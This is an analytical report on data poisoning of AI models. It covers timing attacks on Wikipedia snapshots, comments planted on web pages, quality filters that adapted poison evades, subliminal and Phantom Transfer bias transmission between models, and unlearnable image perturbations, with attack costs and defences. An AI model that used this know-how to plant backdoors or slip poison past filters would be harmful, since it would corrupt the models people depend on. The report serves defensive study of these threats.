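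The 6.5% is better read as the chance that one well-timed edit gets through. An attacker interested in a few articles could raise that chance by trying again. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, instead takes the figure to mean that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. But Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts, and Carlini and colleagues say these measures would probably keep an attacker well below that share.

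Smaller languages are often more exposed. Of 35 non-English Wikipedias analysed, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Snapshots of smaller Wikipedias take less time and are more regular, so attackers can more easily predict when a page will be copied. Developers of multilingual models also tend to rely more on Wikipedia for these languages, because less other text is available in them.

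Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so if the copying were spread over 24 hours, an edit made at a random moment would be copied before they caught it about 10% of the time (2.5/24). Wikimedia could instead hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that editors would revert 90% of bad edits if they had a day to review them, compared with 50% if they had five minutes. Neither method stops a malicious change that looks correct to a human editor.

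Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but in May 2025 the joint guidance still described the snapshots as being taken at known times. Developers don't have to wait for Wikimedia to change the timing. Because the edit history is public, they can compare a snapshot with edits from the following days and drop any text that editors soon removed.

### Comments on other people's pages

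Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training dataset from the Allen Institute for AI. Nearly all the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Hashes do not help with this archive because there is no trusted original to compare a page with, and delaying snapshots does not help because there are no editors to revert a bad change.

Many of these pages let visitors write on them. In July 2026 Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, published a method called HALFLIFE for estimating how often a visitor's comment ends up in training data. It multiplies three probabilities:

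P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

To measure the first term, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them. To measure the second, they replaced comments in the stored copies with their own text, mostly a question and answer totaling about 37 words. They then ran the program that Dolma 3 uses to extract plain text from web pages, which kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

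The third term is the share of pages that pass Dolma 3's filters. Rules on features such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages. A check for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality filter, which scores how useful a page looks, kept 47.1% of the rest. Together, the filters kept 5.5% of the pages. The inclusion probability is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

The planted comments had little effect on whether a page passed the filters. With their original comments in place, 7.2% of the pages passed. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the planted comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, but this did not significantly raise the pass rate. The filters score whole pages, and a short comment is a small part of a page. A page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia easily passed the quality filter.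 Developers who rely on page-level scores should expect them to miss false claims in comments.

### How many pages an attacker would have to try

If each page had a 0.13% chance of getting a document into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in (250/0.0013). If the developer removed 90% of comments during extraction, the attacker would have to try about 1.9 million.

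Most of those attempts would fail because the page takes no comments. An attacker who first searched for pages that do would post on only about 6,500 of the 190,000 (3.4%). In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only about 23% of pages with comments accepted posts from people without an account. The table shows how these facts change the calculation.

| Situation | Pages tried at random | Comments posted |
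|---|---|---|
| As measured | 190,000 | 6,500 |
| Extraction removes nine tenths of comments | 1.9 million | 65,000 |
| Attacker uses only forms that need no account | 840,000 | 6,500 |
| Both | 8.4 million | 65,000 |

Requiring an account to comment means an attacker must search more pages to find suitable ones, but the same number of comments must get through. Removing comments when extracting text from pages raises both numbers tenfold, and the developer can do it without help from millions of site owners.

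These numbers probably overstate what an attacker could achieve. Graf and colleagues posted only on their own test sites, with default settings, so their estimate doesn't account for spam filters or moderators. It also starts from pages already in the archive, but the crawler would have to revisit each page after the comment appeared and before anyone deleted it. The 250 documents in the earlier experiment held about 1,700 tokens each, much of it gibberish, while the planted comments were short, fluent text. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would plant the same backdoor.

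### Advertisements and rewritten text

Advertising is another way to put text on thousands of sites at once, but that text seems unlikely to end up in Common Crawl's archive. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. Most web advertising loads through a script that runs an auction when someone opens the page, and Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts. In 93% of the slots, it had saved only an empty container.

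Some crawlers run a page's scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in an automated browser. Three quarters of the ad slots then held a frame from another site, whose content the browser keeps separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was all leftover code or links that Google had generated, not text from an advertiser. The researchers did not count sponsored articles that publishers place on their own sites.

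Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Rewriting removes some kinds of poison much better than others. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds in pages that had passed the filters, then used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | What the researchers looked for | Share of pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
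| Trigger followed by random characters | Trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repeated instruction | The repetition | 1.0% |
| Trigger followed by a harmful answer | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Trigger followed by a harmful answer | The harmful answer | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting the data with a language model works against backdoors that depend on a rare string, because a paraphrase usually drops a string that has no meaning. It is a poor defence against false claims, because a good paraphrase preserves them. The developer also has to pay to run the model over the whole dataset.

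### What planted comments did to models

Graf and colleagues then trained models on claims of this kind. They chose three pairs of rivals, such as Boeing and Airbus. For each pair, they wrote 60 short exchanges that favoured one side, mixed 40 repeatedly into the training data and kept 20 for testing. They scored each model by how often it gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained on clean data scored between 51% and 57%.

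The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. Poison made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. Afterwards, the researchers fine-tuned each model on clean conversations (instruction tuning). The table shows how many percentage points higher the poisoned models scored than clean ones of the same size. The numbers of poisoned tokens follow from the model sizes and the shares of poison.

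| Parameters | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, the effect depended more on the amount of poison than on its share. The first two rows have similar amounts and similar effects despite a tenfold difference in share, and so do the next two. This agrees with the earlier backdoor experiments, even though these claims have no trigger. But the amounts are large for an attacker who posts comments. At about 50 tokens per comment, 284,000 tokens is more than 5,000 comments in the final data. If 0.13% of the pages tried put a comment in that data, the attacker would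 have to try over four million pages.

Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. With only 20 test exchanges for each pair of rivals, chance could explain some of the small shifts that remain at 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The table shows results for the most conspicuous kind of poison, in which labels marked the user's and the assistant's lines. The version closest to an ordinary comment, which had no labels, shifted the largest model by 18.2 points before instruction tuning and by −0.3 after it, at a poisoned share of 0.1%.

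This looks like the opposite of the agent experiments, where clean fine-tuning made a weak-looking backdoor much stronger. The test format, which also hid the agent backdoors before fine-tuning, may partly explain the difference. Graf and colleagues tested each model in the same format as its poison before instruction tuning, and in a standard chat format afterwards. To check whether a model has retained a claim, a developer should therefore ask about it in several formats, both before and after tuning.

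### Campaigns against crawlers

Poison Fountain, which became public in January 2026, asks site owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to pages of harmful material. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, says these pages probably contain code with logic errors that are hard to detect. Five people are involved, and the one who told The Register about the project works for a large US technology company, according to *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*. The organisers regard AI as a threat and poisoning as a way to fight back. Some sympathisers only want companies to pay for data, and see poisoning as a penalty for those that take it without asking.

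A few hundred pages of faulty code among billions of pages would probably do very little to a model. The organisers took encouragement from Anthropic's finding that a few documents are enough to plant a backdoor, which affects the model only when a trigger appears. Faulty code with no trigger would have to make the model worse at programming in general.

A sceptic in *Poison Fountain*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, argues that many recent gains come from reinforcement learning and from better use of computing power when a model answers, and that poisoned web pages affect neither. This is reasonable for programming skill, because reinforcement learning rewards code that passes tests and so discourages habits that break it. The argument is weaker for backdoors, which largely survived reinforcement learning in the agent experiments. Neither side bases its argument on measurements of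 a model damaged by the campaign.

Iocaine is a free program for website operators that generates endless pages of meaningless text. The site's server sends suspected AI crawlers to iocaine, while ordinary visitors get the real site. Its users mostly want to stop crawlers that ignore requests to stay away and use up server capacity. Filters are good at discarding this kind of text, but iocaine's users can succeed even if no model ever trains on it, because the crawler still hasn't collected the real pages.

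### A false champion within a day

In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a championship that does not exist. He recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the page's claims within 24 hours. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier (2026) presents the story as proof that anyone can poison training data by making a website.

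The speed suggests a cause other than training, because developers need weeks or months to collect text, filter it, train a model and test it before release. Chatbots also search the web when a user asks a question, and a search program passes the pages it finds to the model along with the question. A new page can therefore affect an answer as soon as the search engine lists it.

Other details fit this explanation. When some chatbots' answers noted that the page might be a joke, Germain added a line saying that it was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to treat it as more credible. Editing a web page can't change what a model learned months earlier. A reporter at Business Insider then published a rival page naming herself champion, but it failed. Germain thinks it failed mainly because his BBC article and several blogs had mentioned his claim, giving it more weight in search.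 Less than four hours after Schneier's post appeared, a reader reported that the chatbot Grok already listed it among the coverage of the stunt.

The subject also made the trick easy. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone had searched for the subject before, so one page could dominate the results. Germain found the same method used on more serious subjects, including medical products and personal finance.

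Cleaning the training data would not have corrected the answers about hot dogs, because they came from search results. A search engine can correct them by dropping the page or requiring a second independent source. A developer can tell whether a false answer comes from training data or search by asking the same question with search switched off. The page may still end up in training data later, but by then the data will also include many articles that describe it as a hoax.

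The evidence on the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages, is ambiguous in the same way. The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, estimated that the network publishes more than three million articles a year. The project suspects that the sites are intended for language models because they attract few human readers, but the operators have not explained their motive.

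NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by the network in about a third of its tests. In a study for Harvard's *Misinformation Review* later that year, Alyukov and colleagues found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. They think chatbots refer to such sites mainly when few other sources cover a question. The 5% figure is not directly comparable with NewsGuard's, because NewsGuard tested only claims it had already traced to the network. A chatbot that cites one of these sites most likely found it by searching, so neither study shows that the claims entered a model through training.

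### Source records and third-party text

The joint guidance of May 2025 recommends hashes, random or delayed snapshots, and a signed record of where each item came from and who changed it. Entries can be added to the end of this record but not altered. A developer who finds one bad document can use the record to find every other item from the same source, though the record does not keep poisoned data out.

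The record for a web page should note which parts visitors wrote, as well as the page's address. Otherwise, a comment planted on a newspaper's site would be recorded as the newspaper's text and share its reputation. Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction programs either drop comments or filter them more strictly. They also suggest giving less weight to pages with open comment forms, and comparing successive crawls to find new text from visitors.

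They did not test these measures or estimate what a model would lose. Comments contain much informal writing and practical advice that the main text of a page lacks. Dropping all of them would introduce a bias toward the language of people who publish pages rather than those who reply. The loss may be greater in languages with little text online, where an attacker could also most easily contribute a large share of the data. Filtering comments more strictly, or delaying collection until moderators have had time to delete spam, would keep more of the useful ones.

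For crawled pages, the guidance recommends consensus, meaning that developers trust an item only if it appears on many different sites. This would stop an attacker who owns a few websites, but it would do much less against one who can post the same claim in the comments on several thousand sites, unless the developer excludes comments from the count.

NSA also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples and erase their effect on the model. This can reduce general degradation, but it does little against a backdoor, as the experiments with 250 documents showed five months later.

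Finally, the guidance advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it for now. Most of them would then buy a dataset or a finished model, and the guidance tells buyers to ask the supplier to certify that it is free from known compromised data. A supplier can honestly certify this without having checked, so buyers would learn more by asking which hashes it checked, how it treated visitors' comments, and whether it kept the records needed to remove a bad source later.

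## Filtering and selecting training data

After collecting text, developers filter it and train on what is left. A filter cannot measure how much a document will improve the model, so it measures something easier, such as spelling or resemblance to an encyclopedia. An attacker's document only has to score well on that measure to pass the filter.

### What each kind of filter favours

Filtering for Dolma 3 starts with surface rules, which take little compute. According to Graf and colleagues, these rules discard pages from blocked addresses and pages with an unusual length, odd word lengths, too many symbols or too much repetition. The rules favour text that looks like ordinary prose, whether or not it is true.

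The next step is language identification, in which a small classifier estimates how likely a page is to be in English. Dolma 3 keeps pages that score above 0.65 and contain at least two very common English words. This favours pages in standard English over pages that mix languages, and an attacker's pages pass easily if they are in fluent English.

Deduplication removes repeated documents. It would reduce 250 identical poisoned pages to one, but it compares whole documents, so it doesn't remove a comment repeated under two different articles. In the experiment with planted comments, deduplication made no difference.

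A learned quality score comes from a classifier trained on examples of good and bad text. Dolma 3 uses a separate score threshold for each topic. Some developers instead measure a text's perplexity or its similarity to a trusted collection. All these scores favour text that resembles text someone has already judged to be good.

Developers can also ask a language model to rate documents for clear writing or educational value, and may train a smaller model to reproduce the ratings. Fluent, complete, professional-sounding text gets higher ratings, and an attacker can easily produce such text with another language model.

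### Harmful samples with high scores

Most poisoning experiments add poisoned samples directly to the training data. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) tested what happens when a quality filter screens the data first. They mixed 100 poisoned samples with 1,900 ordinary question-and-answer pairs, used a rating model to discard the lowest-scoring samples, and fine-tuned three chat models on the rest. They gave each model 330 harmful requests, and an LLM judge rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5.

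The researchers used several kinds of poisoned samples. Some paired an openly dangerous request with a compliant answer. Others had no harmful content but were selected, using a method from earlier research, as likely to weaken a model's refusals. The researchers also rewrote harmful samples so that they scored well on the filter and still weakened refusals. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B, which scored 1.28 before fine-tuning.

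| Data discarded | Openly harmful: kept | Harm score | Ordinary-looking: kept | Harm score | Adapted: kept | Harm score | Harm score without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 4.64 | 100% | 3.03 | 100% | 3.94 | 2.74 |
| 10% | 30% | 4.28 | 95% | 2.71 | 100% | 3.71 | 2.92 |
| 50% | 6% | 3.20 | 88% | 2.88 | 100% | 3.95 | 2.45 |
| 90% | 0% | 1.69 | 32% | 1.94 | 91% | 4.01 | 1.73 |

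The filter worked well against openly harmful samples, since most of them were in the lowest-scoring 10% of the data. It removed most of the ordinary-looking samples only when it discarded nearly all the data, because their scores overlapped with those of good data. But these samples did little damage when mixed with the 1,900 ordinary pairs. Training Llama-2-7B on 100 of them alone raised its harm score from 1.13 to 3.08. Training on the mixture gave a score of 2.35, compared with 2.25 for the ordinary pairs alone.

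The adapted samples are the serious problem, because more than 90% of them passed the strictest filter setting on all three models. Models trained on the filtered data had harm scores between 3.30 and 4.01, compared with about 1.7 for models trained on equally filtered clean data. Samples adapted to one rating model also passed filtering by two other rating models more often than the other kinds of samples did, so keeping the choice of filter secret would offer limited protection.

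Li and colleagues also prove that stricter thresholds cannot fully solve this. Suppose an attacker rewrites good samples into poison, changing each score by at most δ. The share of poison that passes a threshold τ is then at least the share of good samples that score τ + δ or more. For example, if 40% of the good samples score above 4.5 and rewriting shifts scores by at most 0.5, a threshold of 4 lets through at least 40% of the poison.

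Adapting text to a filter is probably harder for an attacker who can only add a comment to a web page, because Dolma 3's filters score the whole page. In a fine-tuning dataset, an attacker may write the entire sample.

The harm scores are rough. Five LLM judges' average scores for the same set of answers ranged from 3.17 to 3.58. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also weakened the models' refusals, so the damage from the poisoned data is the difference between a score and the one in the last column.

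### When filtering raises the harmful share

A filter can remove harmful samples and still increase their share of the data if it removes a larger fraction of the benign ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 samples are harmful, and a filter drops half of the benign samples but only 30% of the harmful ones. That leaves 4,950 benign and 70 harmful samples, so the harmful share rises from 1% to about 1.4%.

Filtering multiplies the ratio of harmful to benign samples by *k*_h/*k*_b, where *k*_h and *k*_b are the fractions of harmful and benign samples that the filter keeps. Here the ratio is multiplied by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. The harmful share of the data rises whenever the filter keeps a larger fraction of the harmful samples than of the benign ones, even if it removes many harmful samples.

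Li and colleagues saw this with one selection method even on openly harmful data. The effect was stronger with their adapted samples. After the filter discarded 90% of the 2,000 samples, about 91 of the remaining 200 were poisoned, raising the poisoned share from 5% to about 45%. On Llama-2-7B, the harm score rose from 2.55 to 3.30, although there were fewer poisoned samples.

Whether the number or the share of poisoned samples matters more depends on the attack. For a backdoor with a rare trigger, the number mattered more in the experiments with 250 documents, so removing 30 of 100 poisoned samples helps even if their share of the data rises. For poison that weakens refusals, the share mattered, because ordinary samples also affect how a model answers requests. When Li and colleagues increased the benign data from 900 to 2,900 samples, the harm score fell. A developer who can't tell which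 kind of attack to expect should record both the number and the share before and after filtering.

### Why outlier detection misses coordinated poison

Outlier detection discards examples that look unlike the rest, on the assumption that poison must be unusual to change the model. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five versions on simple classifiers:

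- distance from the average of the example's class;
- distance from that average along the line joining the two classes' averages;
- how badly a model trained on all the data fits the example;
- how much of the example lies outside the main directions in which the data vary;
- distance from the example's fifth-nearest neighbour.

Each detector scores how unusual every example is, and the developer discards the highest-scoring ones, perhaps 5% of each class. This stopped every existing attack that Koh and colleagues tried. They then designed new attacks to evade the detectors. With the detectors running, adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

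The detectors failed partly because they learned what was normal from data that included the poison. Poisoned examples placed close together are each other's nearest neighbours, so none of them looks isolated. A model trained on the poison may also fit it well. An attacker who controls 3% of the data has more difficulty shifting an average, but can keep each example just inside the permitted distance from it. Koh and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, so these figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast.

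Poison that closely resembles clean data is hard to find even without such planning. *Witches' Brew* (2020) reports a test of an outlier detector on small photographs, some of which the attacker had changed in limited ways. Of the 500 images the detector removed, 248 were poisoned, whereas picking 500 at random would have caught 200.

### Training on another model's output

Many developers fine-tune a new model (the student) on answers from an existing model (the teacher) instead of on web data. The training data then reflects whatever the teacher tends to write, including patterns too faint for a reader to notice.

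In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can acquire a teacher model's traits by training on the teacher's text, even when the text is unrelated to those traits. They called this effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. Researchers instruct the teacher to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains more than numbers and separators, then fine-tune the student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "cat".

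A content filter finds nothing to remove because no sample mentions cats. The signal is in small differences in which numbers the teacher picks. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that five tokens in each sequence accounted for about 70% of the measured difference between biased and neutral instructions. The student picks up the bias mainly when it and the teacher derive from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed shift in its activations that reproduces the teacher's bias.

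Later experiments extended the effect beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on the teachers' number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess, and its students cheated in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. A student's accuracy at counting letters also rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. The best steering vector the researchers found reached only 48.8%, so a single vector may not explain everything that passes from teacher to student.

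For the main French and chess results, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which a text dataset does not contain. When the students trained on text alone, Dubiński and colleagues needed 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000 to transfer the French backdoor, and the rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile because it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the instructions used in training, but in only 12.9% without them, close to the original model's 8.9%. Dubiński and colleagues used LoRA for all their students,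 so their results do not show whether the effect occurs without it. LoRA is common, though, especially among developers who cannot afford to train all of a model's parameters.

The effect also occurs in ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) trained a student model on a teacher model's paraphrases of unrelated text. The teacher had a favourite animal, and the training raised the student's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a variant in which the teacher writes nothing, and researchers instead select existing preference data by how closely it agrees with the biased teacher. A developer who uses a language model to rate training data is also letting a model select it, so the rating model needs as much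 scrutiny as one that writes the data.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into an attack that works between different model families. They told a model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, collected innocuous-looking answers from it, and removed visible references to the target. An LLM judge given an exact description of the attack flagged at most 5.8% of the samples. After each of four outlier detectors had filtered the data, GPT-4.1 Mini trained on the remaining samples still named the target in 30% to 82% of its answers. Two of the other filters, a word-frequency check and an LLM judge, caught every sample of a standard backdoor with an odd trigger word.

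Draganov and colleagues conclude that defenders cannot rely on filtering the data to stop this attack, but their results for paraphrasing are more mixed. When another model rewrote every answer, the rate at which GPT-4.1 Mini named Reagan fell from 78% to 24%, and the rate for Catholicism fell from 66% to 32%. The rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%.

In most of these tests, the whole dataset was poisoned. The share of poisoned samples mattered more than their number, since 2,000 out of 5,000 were about as effective as 4,000 out of 10,000. A developer who buys all fine-tuning answers from one supplier is therefore more exposed to poisoning than one who mixes several independent sources.

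### What the defences cost

A limit on how much text any one source can contribute is easy to enforce, but it has to be lower than the amount an attack needs. If an attack needs 250 poisoned pages, a cap of 1,000 pages per site lets the attacker put them all on one site. A cap of 10 forces the attacker to use at least 25 sites, but it also discards nearly all of a large reference work, so low caps suit unknown sites better than sources that someone has reviewed. Low caps do little against poisoned comments spread over thousands of sites. For model-written data, the developer can limit the share that comes from any one teacher model.

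A sample should have to pass separate safety and quality checks, because in a combined score good writing can make up for harmful content. The separate safety check requires another pass over the data. In the study by Li and colleagues, a safety classifier flagged 87 of 100 openly harmful samples, but only 7 of 100 adapted ones and none of the ordinary-looking ones. The check also removes good data. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, a general-purpose LLM judge flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset.

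A learned filter's own training data needs protection. If a developer keeps retraining the filter on documents it has accepted, poison that gets through once can make similar poison look normal the next time. Developers can prevent this by training the filter on a fixed set of documents that people have reviewed, and using hashes to detect changes to the set. But the review takes time, and the filter gradually goes out of date and gives lower scores to new subjects and ways of writing. Comparing documents with a clean set also doesn't reveal poison that closely resembles the clean data. Draganov and colleagues compared word frequencies in their poisoned data with those in a clean version of the same dataset, and found at most 5.4% of the poisoned samples.

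Trial poisoning measures what a filter removes. The developer plants labelled test samples in a copy of the data, as Graf and colleagues did with comments, then runs the filter, counts how many survive and deletes the copy. This requires no model training, so it takes little more work than running the filter again. Counting the surviving benign samples too gives the developer both fractions needed to calculate whether the harmful share will rise.

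The result applies only to the kind of poison planted. The strictest filter in the October 2026 study removed every openly harmful sample but let through more than 90% of adapted ones, so a developer who tested it with only openly harmful samples would have missed this weakness. The number planted matters too, because if none of 1,000 samples survives, the true survival rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who needs 250 documents in the training data would have to submit about 83,000.

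## Choosing how the model learns

After filtering the data, the developer still has to choose how the model learns from what remains. Training favours patterns that reduce errors quickly, and its result depends on the order of the examples. An attacker can exploit either property without adding a wrong label or an odd-looking image.

### Why training favours easy patterns

Training adjusts a classifier's parameters to raise the probability *p* that it gives to the correct label of each example. In a two-class problem with the usual loss, an example's influence on this adjustment is proportional to 1 − *p*, so an example with *p* at 50% has 50 times the influence of one with *p* at 99%. Once an easy pattern has brought *p* to 99%, the example teaches the classifier almost nothing about harder patterns.

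Such shortcuts occur naturally. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that failed to recognise cows once researchers removed the grass behind them. An attacker can also create a shortcut deliberately by adding faint changes, called perturbations, that differ from one class of picture to another.

Yu and colleagues studied four published ways of making perturbations for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They fitted a linear model, which can divide classes only by straight boundaries, to the perturbations without the photographs. It fitted between 91.5% and 100% of the perturbations, compared with 49.9% of the clean photographs.

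To check that this was enough to do harm, they generated random patterns that cluster by class and added them faintly to every training photograph. ResNet-18, a common image network, then classified 13.54% of clean test photographs correctly, compared with 94.69% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. Making the patterns took less than three seconds, even for a set of larger pictures on which earlier methods needed more than seven hours. The patterns had to be coarse to work. When they varied from pixel to pixel, the random cropping and flipping that developers routinely apply disrupted the shortcut, and test accuracy stayed high.

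Data owners can use the same technique to stop others from training on their pictures, and researchers call the result unlearnable data. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) trained a network on such data and then added perturbations from random training photographs to test photographs. The network chose the perturbation's class 96.4% of the time. Without the perturbations, it recognised only 22.4% of the photographs it had trained on.

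A developer who sets aside part of the collected data for testing would see a high score, because that part contains the same shortcut. Accuracy collapses only on photographs from a source the attacker could not alter.

The network learns real features at first. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, found that accuracy on both training and clean test photographs rose for about three passes through the data. Then training accuracy jumped and test accuracy fell.

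The early layers matter most here. Dang and colleagues copied them from a network trained on clean data into a new one, froze them, and trained the rest on unlearnable photographs. This gave higher test accuracy than copying and freezing the late layers.

### How much of the data an attacker has to alter

The collapse to 13.54% required perturbing every training photograph. When Yu and colleagues altered only 80% of them, the network scored 86.3%, almost the same as the 86.5% it reached when trained on only the unaltered 20%. The network learned almost nothing from the altered photographs, but it still learned from the rest.

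Liu and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose a share α of the photographs carries perturbations, and the parameter changes that these call for are perpendicular to those that the clean photographs call for. One training step with learning rate η then changes the loss on the clean photographs by

ΔL_clean ≈ −η(1 − α)‖∇L_clean‖²

where ∇L_clean is the gradient, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. The altered photographs slow learning by the factor 1 − α but never reverse it. Liu and colleagues report measurements that support the perpendicular assumption.

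An attacker who wants to degrade the model overall would thus need to control nearly the whole dataset. Damaging one class is much easier. When Yu and colleagues altered all the photographs in one class of CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 2.7% on that class and stayed at 94.7% on the rest. They also altered the photographs of 50 people in a dataset of faces from 10,575 people. The network then recognised those people 13.6% of the time and the others more than 80% of the time. The developer has to check accuracy on each class separately to notice such damage.

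### What the countermeasures cost

Adversarial training slightly alters each training picture in the direction that most increases the model's loss, then trains the model on the result. These alterations can mask a faint shortcut, but calculating them takes time. UEraser, an earlier research tool, uses strong random changes to the pictures instead.

Dang and colleagues developed staged training, which measures how tightly the network's internal values cluster by class. Tight clusters suggest that the network is relying on a shortcut. When they appear, training resumes from the last saved version with a lower learning rate, reduced first in the early layers. The full method also varies the pictures' colours and ends with a round of fine-tuning.

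The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test photographs, averaged across six network designs. Error-minimising perturbations make the training loss as low as possible, and the robust version is meant to remain effective under adversarial training too. The random patterns come from Yu and colleagues.

| Training method | Clean training data | Error-minimising | Robust error-minimising | Random patterns | Approximate hours |
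|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.2% | 21.5% | 27.5% | 16.5% | 0.8 |
| Adversarial | 78.0% | 78.7% | 43.6% | 50.9% | 5 |
| UEraser | not given | 84.6% | 68.8% | 82.6% | 1.6 |
| Staged, full version | 93.3% | 88.5% | 78.4% | 82.6% | 3–3.6 |

On clean data, adversarial training lowered accuracy by an average of 15.2 percentage points and took about seven times as long as ordinary training. The drop was 51 points for one network design and averaged about 8 for the other five. Staged training did not lower accuracy on clean data, so a developer could use it without knowing whether the data contain a shortcut, but it took more than four times as long as ordinary training.

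JPEG compression is simpler. It discards fine detail, including much of the perturbation. Liu and colleagues compressed CIFAR-10 photographs at different quality settings and measured accuracy on clean test photographs. The linear method in the table is their own and uses a linear model to design the perturbations.

| JPEG quality | Clean training data | Robust error-minimising | Random patterns | Linear method |
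|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 91.5% | 23.2% | 23.9% | 12.9% |
| 90 | 91.0% | 67.2% | 26.2% | 35.3% |
| 30 | 87.7% | 83.6% | 40.2% | 58.4% |
| 10 | 83.9% | 82.8% | 79.3% | 76.7% |

With compression at quality 10, the network scored at least 74% on all eight kinds of unlearnable data tested, but its score on clean data fell by about 7.6 points. Compressing all classes alike is safer than compressing only the pictures from a suspicious source. If those pictures belong mostly to one class, the network could learn the marks left by compression as a new shortcut.

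Someone who knows how a protection works can also target it. One method visibly blurs every picture in a class in the same way. *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (Kim and Sandoval-Segura, 2024) targets this protection by sharpening the pictures by random amounts and removing their finest detail. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 23.25% to 78.53%, compared with 94.34% for clean data. On larger pictures, accuracy reached only 43.08%, about half the 81.76% for clean data.

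### How long the protection lasts

Like any other poisoner, a data owner has to act before the developer does, so the developer can download the picture and wait for a better countermeasure. Even without a countermeasure, the protection can fail if the developer uses the picture for a different purpose or starts from a different kind of model.

Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, trained models to do four tasks at once, including estimating depth and dividing a picture into regions. Existing perturbations did little harm to these models. A shortcut tied to class labels doesn't help a model predict depth, so the model can still learn that task from the picture itself.

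Ye and colleagues also found that protection varies with the network's design. They counted the parameters that still strongly affected the loss during training. With error-minimising perturbations, the count was 19% of normal in ResNet-18 but 157% in a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. However, the count is an imperfect guide to accuracy. With another kind of perturbation, it was 164% of normal in ResNet-18, but the network scored only about 30% on test photographs.

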